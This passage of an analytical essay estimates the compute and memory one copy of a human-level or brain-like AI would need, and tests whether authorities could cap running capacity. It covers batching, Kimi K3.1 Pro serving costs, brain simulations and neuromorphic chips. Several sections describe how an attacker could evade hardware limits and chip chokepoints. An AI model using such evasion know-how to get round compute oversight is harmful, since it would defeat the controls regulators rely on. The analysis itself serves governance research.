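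The spread of the forecast is more informative than the median. In the later reading, the middle half ran from 3.6 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^19, or from less than one H100 to 31,000. The question's standard for "human-level" is also lower than Byrnes's, which should lower the answer. He suggests that the forecasters may be imagining a scaled-up language model that passes the test by brute force, whereas he is imagining a new, much more efficient algorithm.

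Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has guessed far lower than Byrnes. He thinks a superintelligence could probably write a program that runs on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and thinks like a person at human speed. He would not be surprised if human programmers, given perhaps a hundred or a thousand years, could get one working on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes could find no written argument for either claim. The 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and Byrnes doubts that is enough to hold what a person knows. Another critic pointed out that processing live video alone would be too much for the chip.

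Christiano gives a better reason to take low estimates seriously. Chess once seemed to require a lot of human intelligence, yet a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat any person. Byrnes checked this and found that a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. He thinks it's conceivable that something as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would be better at it than people are.

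The chess comparison is more about size than speed, since a strong chess program runs its network many thousands of times before choosing a move. Chess is also a narrow game with fixed rules. Still, the human brain turned out to be a very poor guide to how much machinery is needed to play it.

### What the brain can and cannot show

The brain is good evidence that human-level AI will not always need impossible amounts of hardware. Carlsmith thinks 10^21 FLOP/s is probably more than enough, and one large AI data centre in 2026 runs at that speed.

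It is much weaker evidence about the first human-level AI, which could be as inefficient as Greenblatt suggests. Carlsmith's estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and Byrnes allows a few years for people to make the software efficient. If c starts high and falls as programmers improve the code, a limit on running capacity that works in the first year might no longer work by the fifth.

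The bigger problem is that premise 2 needs a lower bound on c that holds however clever the programmer is, and an estimate of how much processing speed is enough can't establish one. Nothing known about the brain rules out a copy needing only 10^12 FLOP/s. If so, a single H100 can do the arithmetic for a thousand copies.

Christiano also expects that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. This is the closest thing to a lower bound, because a computer would then need roughly the brain's processing power to match it on those tasks. But the tasks may be ones like seeing and moving, which evolution has been improving for hundreds of millions of years. A copy that designs software or plans experiments could do without many of those abilities.

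A copy also needs enough memory and fast data transfer. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips, rather than processing speed, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. Cannell estimates that running a brain model on a graphics card would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, because these cards reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers and the brain's connections are sparse.

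Four values of c cover most of the serious estimates. The table converts each into the number of chips needed, assuming they run at top speed. The last column shows how many copies 1,000 H100s could run, which was the earlier example of how much hardware authorities might reliably find and control.

| c (FLOP/s) | Where it comes from | RTX 4090s per copy | H100s per copy | Copies on 1,000 H100s |
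|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | about 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 12 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10^16 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 120 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 × 10^17 | Metaculus median in January 2023 | 3,600 | 300 | 3 |

At the speeds real programs reach, each copy might need two or three times as much hardware, but that is small compared with the 3,000-fold gap between the top and bottom rows. With 1,000 H100s, an attacker could run 10,000 copies if Byrnes is right, but only three if the 2023 forecasters were right.

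## Memory, and why a single copy is costly to serve

A model's parameters normally have to stay in the machine's memory the whole time the model is running, so a chip that is fast enough to run a model can still have too little memory to hold it. For the leading models of 2026, this memory requirement limits how small the machine can be far more than arithmetic does.

The complaints model from earlier has 100 billion parameters. Developers often round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, before running a model. This slightly reduces accuracy and shrinks the file to 50 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an H100 (80 gigabytes) but not an RTX 4090 (24 gigabytes).

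### How copies share one set of parameters

To write one token, the H100 has to move all 50 gigabytes from its memory to its arithmetic units. At 3.4 × 10^12 bytes per second this takes about 15 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 68 tokens a second. The 2 × 10^11 FLOP of arithmetic for each token takes only 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle almost 99% of the time. The H100 can't use that time to start on the next token, because each token depends on the one before.

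While the chip waits for parameters to arrive from memory, it can work on other people's complaints. Batching does this by serving many requests together, so that the chip uses each block of parameters for every complaint in the batch before it fetches the next block. Each extra complaint adds 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the chip would otherwise be idle for 15 milliseconds. In theory, about 70 copies can run on this H100 at nearly the speed of one.

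Each copy needs its own cache of intermediate results for the text it has read so far, so the software doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, which is typical of current models, and each copy is working with 10,000 tokens of text, each cache takes up 1 gigabyte. The H100 then has room for 30 copies instead of 70.

The memory needed for N copies is:

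memory = P + N × s

Here P is the size of the parameters and s is the size of each copy's cache. In this example the first copy needs 51 gigabytes and the next 29 need one gigabyte each.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on real machines

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) names Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery*). Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of parameters, known as experts, and a small component picks 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so all 896 have to be in memory.

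At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the model would take 1.4 terabytes. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the actual size as 1.56 terabytes, the same as its predecessor, Kimi K3. The file is larger partly because Moonshot left some of the model at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports about the earlier version.

Holding that file in memory takes 20 H100s, which cost about $600,000. One copy writing 100 tokens a second would use only a fiftieth of one H100's computing power. So a single copy needs about a thousand times as much hardware for memory as for computation.

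Nvidia's newer B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for serving models. A server with eight B300s has 2.3 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 barely fits in such a server and that the slightly older B200 chips can serve it only in groups of 16 or more.

Most published speed tests are of K3, but they should be a fair guide to K3.1 Pro because the main design change affects only 24 of the model's 93 layers (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Openzeka (2026), a distributor of Nvidia hardware, tested K3 on eight B300s with different numbers of simultaneous users. The last column of the table assumes each chip rents for $3 an hour, the retail price in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*.

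| Copies running at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Rental cost per copy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | $24.00 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 | $6.00 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 | $1.50 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 | $0.38 |

When the server runs 64 copies, each runs at about a quarter of the speed of a lone copy, which is still faster than most people read. The server's total output is 17 times higher for the same rent.

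Batching works less well here than on the complaints model because different tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, 64 copies would use about two-thirds of them at every step, so the chips would have to read far more from memory than for one copy.

Openzeka's prompts were also very short, at 128 tokens. Lambda, a cloud company, ran K3 on 16 B200s with prompts of 8,192 tokens. With 32 simultaneous requests, each got only 9.3 tokens a second. The chips were different, so the longer prompts may not explain the whole gap, but longer texts do use more memory. K3.1 Pro's cache takes 33 kilobytes per token, so a copy using the model's full million-token limit needs about 35 gigabytes of cache. Eight B300s have roughly 740 gigabytes left after loading the parameters, enough for about 20 such copies.

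Speculative decoding lets a single copy use some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In Openzeka's test, this raised a single copy's speed from 101 to 188 tokens a second. In vLLM's test on a larger machine, speed rose from 118 to 370. With 64 copies, however, speculative decoding cut total output from 1,759 to 717 tokens a second, which Openzeka attributes to the extra work of drafting and checking.

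### What this does to premise 2

For a model like this, c depends on how many copies are running. The first copy needs a whole server, but the next 63 need almost nothing more. If each copy works with 10,000 tokens of text, a hundred copies need only about 5% more memory than one.

The memory requirement helps the plan a little when the number of copies is small. An attacker who wants to run ten copies of K3.1 Pro can't use ten gaming cards and needs a server worth several hundred thousand dollars. But authorities who can reliably find 1,000 H100s would still miss that server, since 24 H100s have enough memory to run the ten copies.

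The plan is weaker when each server can run many copies at once. Dividing 1,000 H100s into groups of 24 makes 41 servers, which run 41 copies at one copy each. If each server could run 64 copies, as the eight B300s did, they would run about 2,600. A regulator who multiplied the hardware needed for the first copy by the number of copies would then overestimate the attacker's needs by a factor of 64.

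Counting FLOP/s, as the revoked American order did for large clusters, can also misjudge their capacity to run AI. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic. Measured this way, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A limit written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth.

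### What runs on smaller machines

People who can't afford the server can compress the model further. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open-weight models, has shrunk K3 to 861 gigabytes at about 2 bits per parameter and 594 gigabytes at about 1 bit. Accuracy in predicting tokens falls to about 90% at 2 bits and 79% at 1 bit, on Unsloth's measure. Even the smallest version is too big for Apple's largest desktop computer of 2026, a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory (Pinggy, 2026).

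A cluster of Macs can hold the model. MindStudio describes one, made of machines that cost about $16,000 each, that ran K3 at 14.7 tokens a second. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application that a cloud service running other models built in 15 minutes.

Another option is to keep most of the parameters on disk and load experts as needed. A fast laptop drive reads perhaps 10 gigabytes a second, and each token needs roughly 20 gigabytes of experts, so every token takes a couple of seconds. A copy can therefore run on a machine without enough memory to hold all its parameters, but very slowly.

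Smaller models avoid the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Korean company LG scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer. Its data end in August 2025.

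Small models have kept improving since then, and they still fit on a single consumer graphics card. Raschka's gallery includes a November 2026 version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits. An RTX 4090 can hold it with room for the cache of about 160,000 tokens, and has enough bandwidth to generate around 70 tokens a second.

Batching also works on small machines. Joshua8 AI's *vLLM v0.16.0 Delivers Up to 20% Higher Throughput on Blackwell GPUs* reports a test of an older model with 30 billion parameters on a single workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The card served 128 requests at once and generated nearly 7,900 tokens a second, or about 60 per request.

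The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Raschka measured how far behind each one was by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters in November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

Other measures give a longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer one for hacking skills. Proprietary developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

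So anyone with an eight-chip server can get a new frontier ability within about three to seven months. If Epoch AI's 2025 finding still holds, anyone with a good gaming card can get it within about a year, at least as far as tests can measure. This weakens premise 2, because the hardware needed for any fixed level of ability keeps shrinking. However, none of these models is a human-equivalent copy, and the first model that is could be much larger.

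### How much memory a brain-like AI would need

Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of 1,250 H100s. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argued that an adult brain uses all those synapses to store only about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit easily on an RTX 4090.

He thinks perhaps a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guessed from the size of language models that this material would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 gigabytes, and even that rate seemed rather high to him.

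This leaves a thousand synapses for every bit. Byrnes's main suggestion is that synapses calculate as well as store information. A computer can keep a fact in one place and use it in a thousand calculations, while the brain may need a thousand synapses to do the same. The brain also duplicates a lot of what it learns. Hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex probably each learn to detect edges, whereas software could reuse one edge detector. Byrnes says he has no comparably neat explanation for most of the rest of the cortex.

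In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text of those books might compress to 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

A copy that needed the full 100 gigabytes would require five RTX 4090s or two H100s. That seems to conflict with Byrnes's estimate, which still gives 75% odds that one gaming card would be enough, but 100 gigabytes is an upper limit and the real figure could be well below it.

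Byrnes sees less of a problem with bandwidth. An RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, and he doubts that a brain consults everything it knows for each thought. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most memories are dormant most of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro works a little like this, since it uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token. The rest still have to be stored, so dormant memories reduce the bandwidth needed but not the capacity.

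Cannell expects memory to be a much bigger constraint, hence his estimate of a thousand graphics chips running copies of one shared network. He points out that a graphics chip can do about a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, whereas a synapse stores information and calculates with it in the same place. Processing a large batch at once is one way to keep such a chip busy.

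Byrnes reports that Cannell raised two objections to a draft of his estimate, but warns that he may have misunderstood them. One is that compressing the brain's memory would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes replies that the brain would then have to get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. His earlier comparison of the two suggested that it does not, but that comparison is too rough to be conclusive.

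Cannell also objects that people are more capable than language models, so people are unlikely to store only a hundredth as much information about language. Byrnes answers that people are better at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which has little to do with how much they have stored. I think Byrnes is right.

 

A 14-gigabyte language model can recall more facts than almost anyone, yet nobody would call it a replacement for a skilled scientist.

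Byrnes has also conceded a point that helps Cannell. He had originally confused the capacity a brain needs to learn with the information it ends up with. A learning system may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas, in case evidence builds up for one of them. After training, a developer can discard most of these ideas and compress the rest, so a finished copy might fit on a gaming card even if one that is still learning does not.

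### Copies that keep learning

Batching saves memory only while all the copies use the same parameters. The parameters of today's models usually stay fixed while people use them, but a brain-like AI might keep changing its own as it works, as a person's brain does. Two copies that started out identical and spent a month in different jobs would then have different parameters. A chip would have to store and read each set separately, and the memory needed for N copies would become:

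memory = N × (P + s)

If 64 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro diverged like this, they would need 64 servers instead of one, and the rent for each copy would go back up from $0.38 an hour to $24. This is an inference from how batching works, since no such AI exists to test.

The table applies the same reasoning to 10,000 copies of a brain-like AI. It counts only the H100s needed to hold the parameters.

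| Parameters per copy | Basis | H100s if copies share parameters | H100s if each copy has its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | Byrnes, 2023 | 1 | 1,250 |
| 100 gigabytes | Byrnes's upper limit, 2024 | 2 | 12,500 |
| 100 terabytes | One byte per synapse | 1,250 | 12.5 million |

In the first row, separate learning makes little difference to the total, because the arithmetic for 10,000 copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each already takes 1,000 H100s. In the second row, it raises the requirement more than tenfold, and in the third, it raises it so far that almost no one could run 10,000 copies. Separate learning could therefore rescue premise 2, but only if each copy needs a lot of memory.

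An attacker could get around this in several ways. The simplest is to let one copy learn a job, then freeze and duplicate that copy. The duplicates could share parameters until they needed to learn something new. Copies could also keep what they learn as written notes, as many of today's AI agents do, and read them back when needed. This takes up cache and probably can't replace every kind of learning, but it doesn't change the parameters.

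Copies could also pool their learning. If the software regularly combined all their changes into one new set of parameters, the copies could keep sharing that set. Developers do something similar in training, when many chips process different data and combine their updates to a single model. Pooling might work less well for copies that learned conflicting habits from their jobs.

Finally, the software could store one shared set of parameters and a small file of changes for each copy. Developers already customise language models in this way. If the changes came to 1% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size, each copy would need about 16 gigabytes, and one server could hold more than 40 copies. Byrnes estimates that a person stores at most about 0.4 gigabytes of new information a year, so in principle the files could be even smaller. But if the learning algorithm slightly changes all the parameters with every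 new lesson, each file could be as big as the model.

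## Whether ordinary graphics chips suit brain-like algorithms

Byrnes estimates that one copy fits on one gaming card by comparing the 10^14 operations a second he allows for a brain with the roughly 10^14 the card can do. But the card gets near that speed only when it can reuse the numbers it fetches from memory. It can do this in dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies one full grid of numbers by another and makes up most of the computation in today's AI.

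Brain activity is sparse. Each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the other 86 billion and, on Carlsmith's figures, fires about once a second or less. In a grid of every possible connection, nearly all entries would be zero at any moment. Spikes also travel to scattered neurons, so a graphics chip simulating them has to fetch connection strengths from all over its memory.

Cannell thinks this mismatch makes graphics chips at least a hundred times worse at running a brain-like AI than you would expect from their rated speed. If he is right, c is much higher than Byrnes believes, and premise 2 is more likely to be true.

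### How many operations each byte has to feed

Multiplying two N-by-N grids of numbers takes about 2N^3 operations but moves only about 3N^2 numbers to or from memory. With N at 1,000, the chip does nearly 700 operations for every number it moves. Multiplying a grid by a single list of N numbers takes about 2N^2 operations and moves about N^2 numbers, so the chip does only about two operations per number, however large the grid is. A single copy of a brain-like algorithm, thinking one thought at a time, mostly does this second kind of multiplication.

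Cannell's figure of 1,000 operations for every byte fetched applies to the least precise arithmetic the chips offer. At 16 bits, an H100 can do about 300 operations per byte, and an RTX 4090 about 80 by its ordinary rating. On work that needs a new byte for every operation, a chip with Cannell's ratio runs at a thousandth of its top speed.

Today's AI companies get around this by batching. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* applies the same ratio to them and concludes that a provider needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to keep its chips busy. If each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day, the provider needs at least 144,000 customers.

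Suppose a brain-like AI sends 10^14 spikes through its synapses each second, and each spike takes one operation and one byte from memory. An RTX 4090 can do the arithmetic, but it can fetch only 10^12 bytes a second, or 1% of what the AI needs. Running one copy would take 100 cards, as Cannell calculated. The cards would cost $160,000 at launch prices and draw 45 kilowatts.

The programmer could instead fill in the missing connections with zeros and treat the network as dense. Cannell thinks this would turn 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 entries, because even neighbouring neurons in the cortex mostly don't connect. Updating 10^15 entries 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

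The table converts these cases into chips, assuming that the machine has enough memory to hold the AI.

| What one copy needs | RTX 4090s per copy | H100s per copy | Copies on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s of dense work (Byrnes) | about 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10^13 scattered bytes a second | 10 | 3 | 340 |
| 10^14 scattered bytes a second (Cannell) | 100 | 29 | 34 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, zeros included (Cannell) | 1,200 | 100 | 10 |

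The last row is possible only if many copies share one grid, since otherwise the chips would again spend most of their time waiting for memory. Batching this way helps the two middle rows much less. If each synapse carries one spike a second and the program moves forward a millisecond at a time, each step uses one synapse in a thousand. Two copies would rarely need the same synapse at the same moment, so the chip would probably have to run thousands of copies to get much use out of each byte it fetched.

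Cannell's case also involves energy. A graphics chip's memory is about 3 centimetres from its arithmetic units, and he calculates that sending a brain's worth of connection strengths over that distance 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain sends only the neurons' signals over such distances, which is about one ten-thousandth as much data.

Byrnes doesn't think the power use would stop anyone. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, which is less than the minimum wage where he lives. Even Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost only $30 an hour at the same rate, though it would be much harder to hide.

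### Rewriting the algorithm for the chip

In all his figures, Cannell assumes that the software copies the brain's wiring. Byrnes compares this to multiplying numbers by simulating a pocket calculator, and thinks a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could avoid copying the wiring.

A brain-like algorithm might be rewritten for ordinary graphics chips without simulating every neuron. For example, the cortex may represent an idea as a random, sparse set of active neurons from an enormous pool, and a computer could give the idea a serial number instead. The cortex also has clusters of about 100 closely connected neurons, called minicolumns. If each cluster acts as a single unit, a programmer could code that unit directly instead of simulating its 100 neurons.

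Neurons are also much slower than chips. They fire at most about a thousand times a second, so a brain that has to react quickly can take only a few steps and has to do a huge amount in each one. A commenter on Cannell's work compared this to calculating a sine. A program that must finish in two clock cycles needs a giant table of stored answers, but a program with 200 cycles can calculate the answer and needs almost no memory. A graphics chip runs through more than a billion cycles a second, so it has time to calculate.

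Cannell's objection that compression requires more computation applies here too. A program may have to read through an entire compressed file to find one item, but it can go straight to that item in a larger file with an index. He thinks brains use larger, faster versions of circuits that language models store in a compact, slower form. As evidence, he cites experiments in which activity inside language models resembled activity in the brain's language areas. Byrnes doubts that these correlations show the two are doing the same computation.

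If Cannell is right about the language areas, though, graphics chips already run a dense version of one of the brain's circuits. He estimated that these areas do about 10^22 operations while a person grows up and learns. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23, about 30 times as many. Some of the gap is probably because GPT-3 read far more text than any person does, though it was also less capable. A thirtyfold gap is substantial, but much smaller than the thousandfold penalty in his ratio.

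Today's models also show that sparse computation can suit a graphics chip. Kimi K3.1 Pro skips most of its experts for each token, but each expert it uses is a contiguous block of parameters. The chip can read that block in one go, rather than fetching single bytes scattered across its memory, and multiply it densely.

Byrnes's reply convinces me that the 100-card figure shouldn't be treated as a minimum. It doesn't show that one card is enough, because nobody has the algorithm, so nobody can check how well it would translate to graphics chips.

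### What brain simulations have measured

In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each neuron was modeled in detail, as hundreds of interacting compartments. An earlier Allen Institute model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe had about 52,000 detailed neurons from one part of the mouse's visual cortex.

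Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, according to GeekWire (2025). The program ran at about 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the Fugaku supercomputer's top speed. Running it in real time would take 32 times that speed, or 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the combined top speed of 230 H100s. Scaling that up by the number of synapses gives roughly 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain.

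That value of c is a poor guide to what an AI needs. The team wanted to study diseases such as epilepsy, so they modelled the electrical behaviour inside each cell. An AI could probably do without most of that detail. The simulated cortex also can't learn, because its connections don't change. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that building a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

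*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a human-scale network of much simpler neurons, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. LineShine uses general-purpose processors, but an earlier project cited in the paper simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips.

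Feng and colleagues' measurements support Cannell's description of the problem. Spike delivery was limited mostly by memory, because the program did very little arithmetic for each fetch. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, which would use only about 4% of a network link's capacity if sent one at a time. The researchers bundled messages together and sent some of them early, which made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard methods.

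They also avoided storing the synapses. The program assigns connections at random from a known starting number, so it can regenerate each one whenever a spike has to cross it. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method wouldn't work for a simulated brain that had learned anything, because its synapses would hold information that the random number generator couldn't reproduce.

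Smaller networks fit on ordinary graphics cards. *BrainFuse* (2026) reproduced an existing simulation of a cortical network on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, and got 1.5 times the throughput of earlier work while using much less energy. Its method included batching several simulations to run side by side.

These experiments are good evidence that copying neurons wastes most of a conventional computer's speed. They are much weaker evidence about c, because nobody has shown that any of these simulations can do useful intellectual work.

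### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips, like neurons, keep memory beside computation and are active mainly when signals arrive. If graphics chips suit brain-like algorithms as badly as Cannell says, neuromorphic chips should be much better at running a brain-like AI.

The best-known example is Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021. Intel has put 1,152 of them into Hala Point, a machine about the size of a microwave oven at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Intel says the machine has a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts, less than four H100s use. Intel's announcement, reprinted in wallstreet-online's *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*, puts the total memory bandwidth at 16 petabytes a second. Matching that from main memory would take about 4,700 H100s.

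Hala Point has less of an advantage on conventional AI work. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point* reports Intel's claim that the machine can reach 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. That is about five times the figure for an H100.

Hala Point also has far fewer synapses than a human brain. Matching the brain's 100 trillion would take about 780 Hala Points, which would contain 900,000 chips and draw 2 megawatts, 100,000 times the power a brain uses.

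Engineers have started to put language models on Loihi 2. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes one with 370 million parameters that avoids matrix multiplication. Each of the model's 24 blocks takes up one chip. Every token has to pass through all 24 before the next can start, so running a single copy leaves most of the chips idle at any moment. The paper's speed and energy figures are estimates based on tests with one chip and with 24. The model is also thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

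SpiNNaker2, designed by researchers in Dresden and Manchester, is closer to an ordinary computer. Each chip has 152 small Arm processors, which have their own memory and send each other short messages. This makes it more flexible than a chip with neurons built into its circuits, but software has to handle more of the computation.

### Spiking language models on ordinary chips

Some developers have instead adapted brain-like features to graphics chips. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted a model from Alibaba's Qwen family into two spiking models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They used hundreds of graphics chips from MetaX, a Chinese company, and about 2% of the data normally needed to train such a model from scratch.

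Their method is a small example of the rewriting Byrnes has in mind. A spiking neuron might send five pulses in a row. That would be awkward for a graphics chip, so the software sends the number 5 instead. Neuromorphic hardware could turn that number back into five pulses. About 69% of the time slots in these spike trains are empty. That is sparse for a language model, but a neuron that fires once a second leaves 99.9% of its millisecond slots empty.

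In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer Qwen model. The conversion took less than 7,000 hours of computing on A100s, the chips Nvidia sold before the H100, and the language model kept more than 95% of the original's average score on general tests. They also simulated a neuromorphic chip for the spiking version. It used 46% to 48% less power and 71% less chip area than a comparable design for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold saving.

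Both projects started from models already trained on an enormous amount of text in the usual way. They show that graphics chips can handle spikes in a simplified form, but they provide almost no evidence on whether those chips can run an algorithm that learns as people do.

### Who makes neuromorphic chips, and what a chokepoint would look like

There are few large neuromorphic machines. Besides Hala Point, Intel built Pohoiki Springs in 2020, with 768 first-generation Loihi chips (ZDNET's *Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons*). Manchester and Dresden have SpiNNaker machines, and Sandia has a SpiNNaker2 system. China's Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey in 2025, with about two billion neurons on 960 chips. Smaller companies such as BrainChip and Innatera sell neuromorphic chips for sensors and other low-power devices.

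If a brain-like AI needed neuromorphic chips like Intel's, authorities would have an unusually good chokepoint. Intel's two machines contain a total of 1,920 chips, far too few to run even one AI with as many synapses as a human brain. Manufacturers would have to make the rest, so governments could license the factories and register the chips from the start, instead of trying to find millions of graphics chips that people already own.

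However, the chokepoint might not last. Existing controls on AI chips depend heavily on the few factories that can make the most advanced ones, but SpiNNaker2 uses a 22-nanometre process, many years behind the leading edge. Darwin Monkey also suggests that American export controls would not keep the technology out of China.

Rager and Webster describe a more extreme possibility, in which networks of tiny wires assemble themselves when someone puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface. This might not require a cleanroom. They worry that researchers, and later hobbyists, could buy kits to make such hardware. For now these networks mostly have short-term memory, and nobody knows how to control their wiring well enough to train them for serious work.

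If ordinary graphics chips can run brain-like algorithms, people already own the hardware. Byrnes cited a figure of 130,000 RTX 4090s sold by January 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. At one card per copy of the algorithm, those cards could run 130,000 copies. At Cannell's figure of 100 cards per copy, they could run 1,300, and only if their owners could link them with fast enough connections. People have bought many more cards since then, and a new rule on sales would not affect the cards they already own.

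I think the first brain-like AI is more likely to run on graphics chips. Researchers test their ideas on the hardware they have, so they are more likely to discover an algorithm that runs tolerably well on it than one that needs a machine nobody has built. Despite his criticisms, Cannell also expects early human-level AI to run on graphics chips. He thinks neuromorphic chips will take over later because they will be cheaper to run. A commenter on the article about memory bandwidth, who had been excited about neuromorphic computing since around 2010, thought it was still about a decade away.

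In that case, neuromorphic chips would make a limit on running capacity harder to maintain. They could use less power per copy and run copies with different memories efficiently, which graphics chips do badly. A limit written in FLOP/s might also miss them. By Intel's efficiency figure, Hala Point does at most as much 8-bit arithmetic as 20 H100s, so an inspector counting operations would treat it as a small server, even though its memory bandwidth equals that of thousands of H100s.

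## When better results are bought with more running time

The estimates of c so far treat the amount of computing a copy does as fixed. But whoever runs a model can choose how much computing it does on each task, and the model usually does better with more. Using more computing in this way is called inference scaling, and it could raise c a lot without any change to the model.

More running time can improve results in three main ways. A model can reason for longer, writing thousands of tokens before it answers. It can make many separate attempts at the same problem. Or several copies can work as a team of agents, with one dividing up the job and the others doing and checking the parts.

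The benefit of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. But someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that tests can check and much harder when it is the design of an experiment.

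### How much extra running is worth

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far extra computing power for running a model (inference) can replace computing power for training it. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's summary in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a tenfold increase in inference can improve results as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The gains often flatten after a few tenfold increases in inference.

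That estimate predates today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. A newer one comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study of public test results done on a MIRI fellowship. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 powers of ten, or 25-fold, although the token counts differ only 14-fold. Both ratios are consistent with the 2023 estimate.

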